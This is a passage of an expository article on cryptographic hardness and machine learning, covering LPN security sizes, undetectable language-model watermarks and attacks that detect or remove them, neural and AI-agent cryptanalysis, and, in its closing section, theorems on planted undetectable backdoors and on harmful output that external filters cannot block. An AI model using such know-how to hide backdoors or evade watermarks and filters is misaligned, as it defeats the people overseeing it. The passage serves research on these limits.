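Bhattamishra tested the new algorithm on small transformers trained on 11 artificial languages, whose automata had between 2 and 86 states. For languages of nested brackets, about 100 generated strings were usually enough to recover the right automaton. For parity, the correct automaton has two states, but the extracted one was much larger because the transformer had not learned the rule perfectly. Every string the transformer generated was correct, but the extracted automaton revealed other strings on which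 the transformer was wrong.

This method would be hard to scale to human language. Four kinds of brackets nested up to three deep require 86 states, and nesting them up to 20 deep would require more than a trillion.

### What web text and rewards provide

During pretraining, a model cannot ask questions and has to learn from what people have written. Textbooks, forum answers and scientific papers contain many derivations, but writers skip steps that seem obvious and leave out most of their failed attempts. The parity example shows that such gaps can make the search vastly longer. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when learning stays feasible if some steps are missing.

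Developers put considerable effort into making solutions more uniform. For NuminaMath-CoT, a training set that combines school exercises, olympiad problems, forum posts and synthetic data, they translated the solutions and rewrote them in a common format. Another set, MathInstruct, has explanations in words for some questions and executable programs for others, even when the questions are similar. This resembles the case where the source depends on the input, though nobody has shown that the choice of style in MathInstruct is cryptographically hard to predict. Models have learned successfully from mixed data, which suggests that the choice usually isn't that hard to predict.

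Web text is least likely to contain the steps that would break a cipher. A fully worked RSA decryption would show which powers of the ciphertext the key's owner multiplied together, and those powers reveal the secret exponent, so people who want to keep a key secret do not publish one. Worked steps can therefore make many ordinary skills learnable, as Guerzhoy also suggested, without making encrypted text any easier to predict.

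Reinforcement learning can make up for some missing steps. The model writes its own solutions, and training makes those that end in the right answer more likely. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, the learner still receives only inputs and final answers. The 2025 hardness theorem of Joshi and colleagues therefore applies to any efficient training of this kind that starts from scratch. Sparse parity is a hard case because a wrong method still earns the reward half the time.

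A model is more likely to find correct solutions to learn from when pretraining has already taught it most of the steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and its answer is too long to guess. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, about one attempt in nine succeeds, and 20 attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If it gets each step right only 10% of the time, it needs about ten billion attempts on average to produce one. If the problem is to find a random 128-bit key, with no credit for a partly correct one, the model would almost certainly never earn a reward.

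## What does asymptotic hardness say about a system of fixed size?

An asymptotic hardness theorem could be true even if some algorithm recovered every key of up to 1,000 bits and failed on all longer ones. A trained language model and any particular task each have a fixed size, so such a theorem alone does not rule out anything the model might do.

Cryptographers have the same problem with bank cards, whose keys also have a fixed length. They choose a key length at which the best known attack would take more computation than anyone could carry out.

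### From a theorem to a figure

An instance of learning parity with noise (LPN) might have a 100-bit secret and one answer in ten flipped. Trying every secret would take up to $2^{100}$ attempts. An attacker can instead pick 100 examples, assume that all their answers are correct, and solve for the secret by Gaussian elimination. All 100 are correct with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Some sets of examples also leave the secret undetermined, so the attack needs about 130,000 attempts on average. Each takes about a million bit operations, so a laptop can finish within minutes. The 100-bit secret therefore offers at most 37 bits of security.

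A designer needs a secret of about 650 bits for this attack to require $2^{128}$ operations, or more bits to allow for better attacks. The LPN assumption is the same for both sizes, although only the larger secret provides any protection.

A proof can also guarantee less security than it assumes. Yao's theorem turns a test with advantage 0.1 on million-bit strings into a next-bit predictor that beats chance by one part in ten million. An attacker would have to run this predictor about $10^{14}$ (or $2^{47}$) times before its advantage became noticeable. So even if breaking the generator by prediction always took at least $2^{128}$ operations, the proof would only guarantee that the test takes at least about $2^{81}$.

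The proof that pseudorandom functions (PRFs) are hard to learn turns any successful learner into an attack on the PRF. The attack takes little more computation than the learner, because it only adds a check of the learner's hypothesis on new inputs, about 100,000 of them for a learner with 51% accuracy. So if the best attack on the PRF takes $2^{128}$ operations, training a model to that accuracy must take about as many.

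### How far a training run gets

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run of known size, which Epoch AI estimates at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just under $2^{89}$. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether any run would reach $10^{27}$ operations before June 2027.

Companies rarely publish the number of operations in a training run, but a reasonable round figure for a frontier run is $10^{27}$, or about $2^{90}$. The hardware for a run of that size exists. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one site, Colossus 2, to be capable of more than 40 such runs each month by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations by the usual estimate, so this comes to about $10^{27}$ operations a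 month.

Even if each operation could test a whole key, a run of $2^{90}$ operations would cover only one in 340 billion of the $2^{128}$ possible 128-bit keys. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a single run would reach $2^{128}$ operations in about 16 years, and $2^{256}$ about 55 years after that.

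A neural network that broke a cipher with a 40-bit key would not contradict any hardness theorem. There are about a trillion such keys, and a laptop that tests 100 million a second can try them all in three hours. Breaking the generator with a 50-bit seed would not contradict a hardness theorem either, since simple algebra breaks it even though it fooled four small discriminators.

### A watermark in the random choices

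Watermarking applies these theorems directly to language models, because its designers deliberately make watermarked output indistinguishable from ordinary output. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that the model's owner can detect with a secret key. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows how to add one without changing the output in any way a user could notice.

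In their definition, a distinguisher is given everything except the key and can send any prompts to the original model and to a second system, which is either the same model or its watermarked version. The watermark is undetectable if the two cases are computationally indistinguishable. Therefore, no efficient measure of quality can show any loss from an undetectable watermark.

The definition compares a model's marked text with its unmarked text, not with human text. A commercial detector could flag every marked essay as machine-written without contradicting the theorem, since it would flag the model's unmarked essays too.

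The scheme treats text as a string of bits. GPT-4 has 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to number them. For each bit, the model gives a probability $p$ that it is 1. An ordinary program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $u \le p$. The watermarked version does the same but computes its random numbers from the secret key. The detector recomputes them and gives the $j$-th bit, $x_j$, a score:

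$$s_j = \ln\frac{1}{u_j}\ \text{ if } x_j = 1, \qquad s_j = \ln\frac{1}{1-u_j}\ \text{ if } x_j = 0.$$

The scores average 1 in text written without the key, while the expected score in marked text is $1 + H\ln 2$, where $H$ is the entropy of the bit. The expected score in marked text is about 1.69 when the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and falls to 1 when the model gives one of them all the probability. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities.

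If every answer used the same random numbers, their first bits would all be biased in the same direction, and users could notice. Christ and colleagues therefore compute the $j$th number as $F_k(r, j)$, where $F_k$ is a PRF with key $k$ and $r$ is a label unique to the answer. The detector has to find $r$ from the text alone, so the scheme uses the opening of the answer as $r$. The model generates this opening with ordinary randomness, and it ends once the model's choices add up to $\lambda$ bits of entropy. The detector tries each possible opening of the text as $r$.

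To prove that the mark is undetectable, Christ and colleagues replace the PRF with a truly random function. Any distinguisher that could detect the change would break the PRF. With a random function, the marked answers follow exactly the model's original distribution unless two of them share a label. A new label matches any given earlier one with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$, so the chance of a repeat among $t$ answers is at most about $t^2/2^{\lambda+1}$.

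This bound can be computed for a system of any fixed size. With $\lambda = 128$ and a trillion answers, it is about $10^{-15}$. With $\lambda = 40$ and a million answers, it is 0.45, which guarantees very little.

The detector shows that asymptotic settings can be awkward in practice. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 2 bits of entropy each, the watermark raises the total score by about 1,300, or ten standard deviations, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But the published detector requires $\lambda$ standard deviations, so that false alarms become negligible as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 128$, the answer would have to be about 145,000 tokens long to reach that threshold. A company could use a lower threshold and calculate the false alarm rate directly.

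Some limits apply to every undetectable scheme. If a prompt has only one sensible answer, there are no random choices in which to hide a mark. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks answers with only $t$ bits of entropy, someone can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in $t$. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) returns to this problem. Christ and colleagues also prove that an observer with exponential computing time can detect any useful watermark, so undetectability can hold only against observers with limited computing time.

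### Pseudorandom codes

The 2023 scheme is easy to damage because changing a single word in the opening changes the label. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduces a watermark that survives random changes throughout the text. The watermark uses an error-correcting code whose codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key.

The decoding key is a list of parity checks. Each check names $t$ of the codeword's $n$ positions, and the bits there must add up to an even number. To mark an answer, the program picks a random codeword that passes all the checks, flips some of its bits at random, and uses the result in place of ordinary random bits. Each codeword bit makes the matching bit of text more likely to agree with it. The detector reads the text as a damaged codeword and counts how many checks it passes. Unmarked text passes about half. If each bit is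 wrong with probability $\rho$, marked text passes a fraction

$$\frac12 + \frac{(1-2\rho)^t}{2}.$$

When 10% of the bits are wrong, a parity check on 3 positions holds about 76% of the time, and a check on 14 positions holds about 52% of the time. Random bits would pass either check 50% of the time. With thousands of checks, even the smaller excess over 50% can be detectable.

If LPN is hard, these noisy codewords look random even to someone who knows the code. But a description of the code must also hide its parity checks. Christ and Gunn give two proofs that it does, one from a stronger LPN assumption and one from the planted XOR assumption. Under the planted XOR assumption, nobody can efficiently tell a random collection of bit strings from one that secretly satisfies a parity check on a few positions.

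A larger $t$ makes the checks harder to find but weakens the detector's signal. If $t$ is fixed, an attacker can try all the roughly $n^t$ possible checks in polynomial time. But the signal shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows, so $t$ can grow only about as fast as $\log n$. A search then takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps. This is more than any polynomial, so the asymptotic theorem holds, but it grows far more slowly than the number of steps needed to search for an ordinary key.

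The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper made the planted XOR assumption for a number of strings proportional to $n$. An anonymous reviewer pointed out an earlier result showing that the assumption is false in that case. Christ and Gunn then reduced the number to $n^{1-c}$, for some constant $c > 0$, and kept all their results.

### What the codes cost to break

Christ and Gunn did not give a code length or a security level in bits. In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) supplied realistic values and calculated how much computation attacks would take. They also examined an image version designed by Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, which hides the codeword in the random noise that an image generator starts from.

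The table gives Wang and colleagues' estimates of the number of operations. They use the number of possible checks as the nominal security level.

| Watermark | Code length in bits | Positions per check | Possible checks | Cost of detection | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $2^{17}$ | 3 | $2^{48}$ | $2^{21}$ | $2^{72}$ |
| Text | $2^{17}$ | 7 | $2^{107}$ | $2^{43}$ | $2^{74}$ |
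| Text | $2^{17}$ | 14 | $2^{202}$ | $2^{94}$ | $2^{73}$ |
| Images | $2^{14}$ | 3 | $2^{39}$ | $2^{22}$ | $2^{57}$ |
| Images | $2^{14}$ | 7 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{45}$ | $2^{49}$ |

A computer performs $2^{22}$ operations, about four million, in a fraction of a second. The image scheme has less than 46 bits of security against detection at every setting tested, so a machine doing a billion operations a second could detect the watermark in less than a day. Removing a text watermark takes far more computation, but $2^{74}$ operations is still less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier training run.

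These attacks use the public encoding key, which lets anyone add a watermark but is not supposed to help anyone detect one. A company that kept this key secret would not be exposed in the same way. But Christ and Gunn's theorem guarantees undetectability even when the key is public, so the attacks break that guarantee at these sizes.

Detection takes little computation partly because an attacker can search for the two halves of a check separately and then match them. The number of steps this takes is roughly the square root of the number of possible checks.

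Another is a flaw in how the published programs generate keys. For a text watermark with 3 positions per check, the program builds about 130,000 rows of the public key by adding pairs of rows from a pool of about 1,300. Only about 860,000 pairs exist, so some rows are bound to repeat. In every codeword, the positions that correspond to repeated rows are equal except for noise, and counting how often they agree reveals the mark. Wang and colleagues propose a slower way to generate keys that makes repeats very unlikely. The flaw is unrelated to the LPN and planted XOR assumptions, so no proof about them would have revealed it.

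The operation count for removal comes from the same weakness as in the 100-bit LPN example. An attacker who works out which bits the encoder flipped can do more damage than random edits of the same size would. In the text scheme, the hidden string behind each codeword has only 48 to 202 bits, and finding it takes about $2^{22}$ attempts at every setting. Wang and colleagues allow $2^{51}$ operations per attempt for the algebra. That seems more than so few unknowns would need, so the true count may be well below $2^{72}$.

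Constants that an asymptotic proof ignores also matter for a system of fixed size. Wang and colleagues corrected an error in Christ and Gunn's formula for the largest usable $t$. Both versions grow like $\log n$, so the theorem is unaffected. But for a code of $2^{17}$ bits at the noise level Wang and colleagues assume, the correction lowers the limit from 19 positions to 14.

### Fitting a secure code into an answer

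Wang and colleagues estimate that 128-bit security against removal needs a code of more than $2^{24}$ bits, about 17 million. They compare this with the longest output of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, $2^{15}$ tokens, but the two figures are in different units. At the 32 bits per token that they allow, $2^{24}$ bits is about 524,000 tokens, or 16 times GPT-4.1's limit. At 18 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of 152,000, it is about 930,000 tokens.

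Output limits have since risen. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, can write up to 128,000 tokens, about a seventh of that length. But the length of the text that someone wants to mark matters more than the maximum. A 750-word essay is about 1,000 tokens, or 18,000 bits, so a code of 17 million bits will not fit into it.

Wang and colleagues also found a more basic problem when they tried the text scheme on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with answers of 1,024 tokens. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the model's choices had so little entropy that even the key holder could not detect the watermark. At 1.4, detection worked for 60% of answers, but the text often switched between languages. At 1.8, where the researchers tested their attacks, the text was nearly unreadable. Their results therefore show that the code is weak at this size, but not that anyone can spot a watermark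 in a working chatbot's text.

The image scheme produces good images. Before these attacks, Gunn, Zhao and Song had trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and it failed. At 3 positions per check, Wang and colleagues' two detection methods caught 93% and 96% of marked images without flagging any unmarked ones. The classifier's failure was weak evidence of security, although it had a harder task because, unlike those methods, it did not have the public key.

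### Later designs

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust implies a pseudorandom code, so designers who want such a watermark cannot avoid these codes and can only build better ones. In December 2025, Christ, Gunn and three colleagues proposed a code meant to resist attacks that take about $n^{\log n}$ steps. Its security depends on a newer conjecture about codewords whose positions have been secretly shuffled.

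*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) bases undetectability directly on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn the parity of $\log n$ hidden bits out of $n$ when a third of the labels are wrong. At $n = 1{,}024$, there are about $2^{78}$ ways to choose the ten hidden positions, which is fewer than the number of operations in a frontier training run, so a real system would need a larger $n$.

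Other designs add protections. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) aims to stop people from forging a company's mark while keeping marked text indistinguishable from the model's ordinary output. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype with detection keys that work only on certain marked content. For example, a conference could give an organizer a key that works only on papers in one subject, and the marks on other papers would stay undetectable to the organizer.

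At least one limit on robustness needs no hardness assumption. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no watermark of this type can reliably survive independent changes to more than half of its bits. Replacing every bit with a random one changes only half of them on average, but removes all information about the original. They also found that a routine edit to images marked with Gunn, Zhao and Song's scheme flipped about half of the hidden bits and erased the watermark without visibly changing the images.

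Undetectability doesn't prevent removal either, especially when the public can use the detector, as with Google's SynthID watermark. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, designed an image watermark for this situation. They prove that an efficient attacker who can submit a batch of images to the detector does at most negligibly better than someone adding random noise about 1.4 times as strong. But this guarantee is asymptotic too. The two image generators they tested start from 16,384 and 65,536 random numbers, and Wang and colleagues broke the earlier image scheme at the smaller size.

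## Can neural networks break pseudorandomness in practice?

Trained networks failed to detect both Chen and colleagues' 50-bit generator and Gunn, Zhao and Song's image watermark, although simple algebra or counting could have detected them. Yet by 2026, AI systems doing a different kind of work from these networks had found attacks that human cryptographers had missed.

One approach is to train a network on the output of a cipher or generator and see whether it can predict further output. The learning theorems apply directly to this approach, and they imply that no feasible training method will work if the cipher is secure. The other approach is to give a language model the cipher's design and let it work as a cryptanalyst would, by reasoning, writing programs and testing them. The theorems don't rule out success here, because they all assume that some problem is hard, and a cryptanalyst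 may discover that it isn't.

### Predicting simple generators and ciphers

Most software gets its random numbers from fast generators that were never meant to resist an attacker. The classic kind, a linear congruential generator, computes each number from the previous one:

$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

With $m = 16$, $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and a starting value of 1, the outputs are 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on. Anyone who knows $m$ can work out the rest of the sequence from the first three outputs. These rise by 7 and then by 3, and 5 is the only multiplier that turns 7 into 3 modulo 16, so $a = 5$. The first two outputs then give $c = 8 - 5 \times 1 = 3$.

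In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), Tao, Doshi and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from many such generators and tested them on new values of $a$ and $c$. The transformers learned to predict sequences with moduli up to $2^{32}$ when the modulus was fixed, and up to $2^{16}$ when the modulus was also new. In the latter case, accuracy rose sharply once the network had three layers.

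The transformers exploited a real weakness that is visible even in the small example, where the last binary digit of the outputs alternates between 1 and 0 and the last two digits repeat every four steps. They learned to factor the modulus, represent numbers by digits based on those factors, and predict the digits in turn. If the modulus was new, they first estimated it from the numbers in the prompt.

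Permuted congruential generators hide this pattern by shifting, rotating and cutting off bits before each output. The numerical library NumPy uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models of up to 50 million parameters to predict small versions, with moduli up to $2^{22}$. The models predicted the outputs almost perfectly, even when each output was a single bit. But the number of outputs they needed to see first grew with the square root of the modulus, and for moduli of $2^{20}$ and above they learned only if the training data also included smaller moduli. NumPy's version has a modulus of $2^{128}$. If the square-root trend continued, predicting it would take about nine million billion ($2^{53}$) times as many outputs as the largest version tested.

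No one has proved these generators secure, and their designers don't claim to have a proof, so the results don't contradict any theorem. They show that training can find hidden arithmetic that a person looking at the numbers would probably miss.

*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (Korrapati, Mendoza et al., 2025) tested a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on substitution ciphers, which replace each letter of the alphabet with another. Each prompt used a new random key and alternated encrypted letters with the originals, and the model had to decrypt the next letter. There are about $2^{88}$ possible keys, far too many to memorize. The model did slightly better than a program that stored every pair already shown and guessed common letters for the rest. The model also worked on random letters instead of English, though it needed more examples.

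An 88-bit key offers little protection here because an attacker can learn it one letter at a time. If the text is random, an attacker who has seen 60 pairs already knows the next letter about 90% of the time. A modern cipher prevents this piecemeal approach because a partly correct key decrypts nothing.

### Shortened ciphers, small lattices and structured codes

A block cipher scrambles its input in repeated rounds, and cryptanalysts measure their progress on versions with fewer rounds. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network on Speck32/64, a small 22-round cipher designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Given two ciphertexts, the network predicted whether the original messages differed in one particular pattern or were unrelated. Its accuracy was 92.9% after five rounds, 78.8% after six, 61.6% after seven and 51.4% after eight, compared with 50% for guessing.

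Gohr attacked an 11-round version by guessing part of the key for the final rounds, undoing those rounds and using the network to check whether the result looked right. This took about $2^{38}$ operations, compared with $2^{46}$ for the best earlier attack. Bao, Guo and colleagues extended the method to 13 rounds in 2022. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists a 14-round attack as the best of any kind, at about $2^{61}$ operations. That leaves eight rounds of the full cipher as a safety margin.

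Researchers have also used transformers to attack learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem behind much post-quantum encryption. In 2022, Wenger, Chen and colleagues began a series of attacks called SALSA, which train a transformer on LWE examples and then recover the secret from the model's outputs on chosen inputs. These attacks need secrets that are mostly zeros. In *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024), Wenger, Saxena and colleagues report that SALSA and a non-neural attack recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero entries in 28 to 36 hours, at the dimensions of the smallest version of the Kyber encryption scheme. Normal secrets for that version have about 350 non-zero entries out of 512.

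Neural networks have come closest to a standard cryptographic assumption with error-correcting codes. In the McEliece cryptosystem, the public key is a matrix that describes a code. The code has a hidden structure that lets the key's owner correct errors, but the scrambled matrix is meant to look random. In *AI for Code-based Cryptography*, Malhou, Perret and Lauter trained a transformer to tell such matrices from random ones. Anyone can generate new keys, so there was no shortage of labeled examples.

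At toy sizes, the transformer was highly accurate at identifying Goppa codes, the kind used in the Classic McEliece encryption scheme, and it beat the best algebraic tests in some settings. Malhou and colleagues could apply it to longer codes, without retraining, by deleting columns from the larger matrices. It could also fill in missing entries of a Goppa code's matrix, which suggests that it had learned more about the code's structure than a simple statistical test would need.

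Human researchers had been weakening the same assumption, that the matrix looks random, for a decade. Their latest algebraic test works on a broad range of codes in less than exponential time. In August 2026, Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* mentioned another important distinguishing attack on Classic McEliece. Nobody has a general way to turn a distinguisher into a method for reading McEliece messages, so the assumption can fail even if the encryption holds.

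### Language models as cryptanalysts

Fluri and colleagues tested whether language models can find attacks for themselves. Most of their 191 tasks use designs that entered competitions run by NIST, the US standards institute, and did not win. A model working as an agent reads the design's source code and documents, then submits a program that plays a security game against a controller. The controller holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the game permits. The program can win by, for example, recovering the key or forging a message. The benchmark runs each program again with fresh random keys, so no human has to judge whether an attack succeeded.

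They tested Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

| Targets | Number of designs | Results across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Designs with a known practical attack | 49 | 32 to 42 broken |
| Designs with no known practical attack, at full strength | 142 | 6 to 12 broken |
| Weakened versions of those 142 designs | Usually three versions each | 24 to 61 versions broken |

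The models could have succeeded by recalling published attacks on the 49 designs, so Fluri and colleagues examined the records of successful attempts. In many of them, the models had found a different weakness or a variant of the known attack. In most failed attempts, the model identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before it had working code.

Two of the findings appear to be entirely new. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, using the same two queries. Mythos 5 also found an attack on KINDI, a post-quantum scheme, that exposed an error in its published security proof. These weaknesses are in particular designs, and the general problems behind those designs could still be hard.

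The scores for weakened versions are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 helped choose the smaller sizes for many designs, and this sometimes introduced accidental flaws that models exploited. Difficulty can also change abruptly from one weakened version to the next. The best attacks on AES take about $2^{16}$ operations for five rounds, $2^{40}$ for six and $2^{99}$ for seven. The smallest standard version has ten rounds, so we can infer little about the full cipher from a break of six.

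### Attacks from 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic announced two results its researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's standardization process the next day.

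The other attack was on a shortened version of AES. Human Progress' *ai model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that it is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier attacks, which removes about 8 to 10 bits of security. Claude developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains why this attack is harder to check than the one on HAWK. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. When an attack is still too slow to run, its speed-up needs a proof, and experts have to make sure that the proof establishes the right statement, even if a computer has checked it.

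AI agents have also made known attacks cheaper. In September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit RSA challenge number, about 862 bits long. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu used the standard method, the number field sieve, and that coding agents helped adapt the programs to graphics chips. The computation cost about $414,000. The same month, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). RSA keys typically have at least 2,048 bits.

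In November, a Google system proved a much better guarantee for how the time to factor a number grows. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) gives the old bound, from 1992, as $L_N[1/2, 1]$ and the new one as $L_N[1/3, 105]$. These stand for

$$e^{(\ln N)^{1/2}(\ln\ln N)^{1/2}} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{105\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}},$$

ignoring smaller terms. The new bound grows more slowly, but the constant 105 makes it useless at ordinary sizes. For a 2,048-bit number, it comes to about $2^{6400}$ operations, compared with $2^{146}$ for the old one. The number field sieve should need about $2^{117}$ by the usual estimate, though nobody has proved that it always runs that fast.

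Anthropic's lattice result, published on November 30, has a similar limitation. Many post-quantum schemes keep their keys small by using structured lattices, which have extra symmetry. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on these lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards for encryption and signatures rely on related problems.

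A group of 21 cryptographers reviewed the result and concluded that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports. The algorithm gains its advantage as each structured block grows, but the standards keep the block size at 256 and use more blocks for higher security. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic expresses less long-term confidence in structured lattices but more in unstructured ones, thanks to three other papers released the same day.

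### Claims that no longer hold

The SpoC, HAWK and AES results disprove the claim in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) that language models "fail comprehensively at algorithm-level cryptanalysis". Mothukuri and Parizi blamed the architecture of neural networks and did not expect larger models to do better.

Their main evidence was CipherBank, a benchmark that gave 18 models 2,358 messages to decrypt. The best model solved 45% of them, and every model scored zero on AES, RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. But human experts would also score zero on properly encrypted AES messages without the key. The test showed that the ciphers worked, but it could not show whether a model could find a flaw in a new design.

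Mothukuri and Parizi also cite a proof that transformers cannot combine functions over large domains, something a cipher with many rounds requires. That could limit what a transformer computes on its own, but an agent can write a program to do the computation and run it on an ordinary processor.

Nobody has yet publicly shown a practical attack on full AES or on RSA with 2,048-bit keys. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5 may change what people believe about some systems in use, but the companies have not named an algorithm, described a method or said how much computation an attack would take. They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

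The companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards, which do not share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves, though it does not confirm either. In late November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had repeated rumors of a fast factoring method. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he later cautioned that the results he was almost certain the labs had were far from fast factoring. NIST now plans to reassess how long the older algorithms can provide adequate protection, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

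### What a broken assumption takes with it

A hardness theorem is useful only if its assumption holds, but breaking one assumption doesn't affect theorems that rely on others. The table lists the main assumptions and their status in early December 2026.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Some one-way function exists | Pseudorandom generators and functions in general, and the hardness of learning Boolean circuits | Unproved, with no attack that covers all candidates |
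| AES is a secure pseudorandom function | Fortnow's example of data that a model can represent but not learn | Practical attacks reach six of at least ten rounds |
| Factoring and RSA are hard | Kearns and Valiant's and Kharitonov's theorems | An 896-bit number factored; the December disclosure leaves the rest uncertain |
| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Klivans and Sherstov's theorem on halfspaces and Song's on score estimation | Anthropic reports no new attack |
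| Structured lattice problems are hard | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | A quasi-polynomial quantum attack on some problems, useless at present sizes |
| Goldreich's local generator is secure | Chen and colleagues' theorem on GANs | Some proposed sizes broken, but no polynomial-time attack at modest stretch |
| The exponential time hypothesis | Limits on how fast many search problems can be solved | False |

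Refuting a major hardness assumption does not necessarily break encryption, as the last assumption shows. OpenAI's refutation gives an algorithm that counts the solutions of certain logical formulas in less than exponential time. Someone could write the search for an AES key as such a formula, but it would need tens of thousands of variables to describe every step of the cipher. An algorithm can be subexponential in that number and still be far slower than trying all $2^{128}$ keys. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that MIT's Ryan Williams asked OpenAI whether the result broke any encryption, and that the company had checked and was reasonably sure it did not. Researchers have since used the result to build slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices, so it does have some cryptographic consequences.

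One-way functions could still exist even if all public-key encryption were broken. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo called such a world Minicrypt, and Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), mentions it as one way AI cryptanalysis could turn out badly. In Minicrypt, RSA and Regev's lattice cryptosystems would be insecure, so the proofs that formulas, finite automata and intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn would have to rely on other assumptions. Pseudorandom functions would still exist, and general Boolean circuits would still be hard to learn.

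A network may be unable to learn a cipher from samples even if the cipher has been broken. The attack on SpoC uses two carefully chosen queries and a program built around a flaw in the design. A transformer trained only on random SpoC ciphertexts might never find that flaw.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the claim that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix in every case. Cryptography needs functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, even for programs that manipulate individual bits. These proofs do not show that any such function exists.

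## Do theorems about specially constructed models apply to trained ones?

Several theorems in AI safety, like Chen and colleagues' theorem about generators that fool all discriminators, show that there exists a model with a flaw that no feasible check can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change a model's answers, that no efficient check can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can produce harmful output that no efficient filter outside the model can reliably block. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions.

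A researcher needs only one example to prove that such a model exists, and can design it freely. The proof doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces a model like it, or how often.

### The backdoor game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied the conditions under which a defender can catch a backdoor at the moment someone uses it. This is easier than the task in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, where the defender has to judge a model without being given a suspicious input.

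Their game concerns a class of functions that label each input 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a certain size:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A referee draws a random input $x^*$ from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
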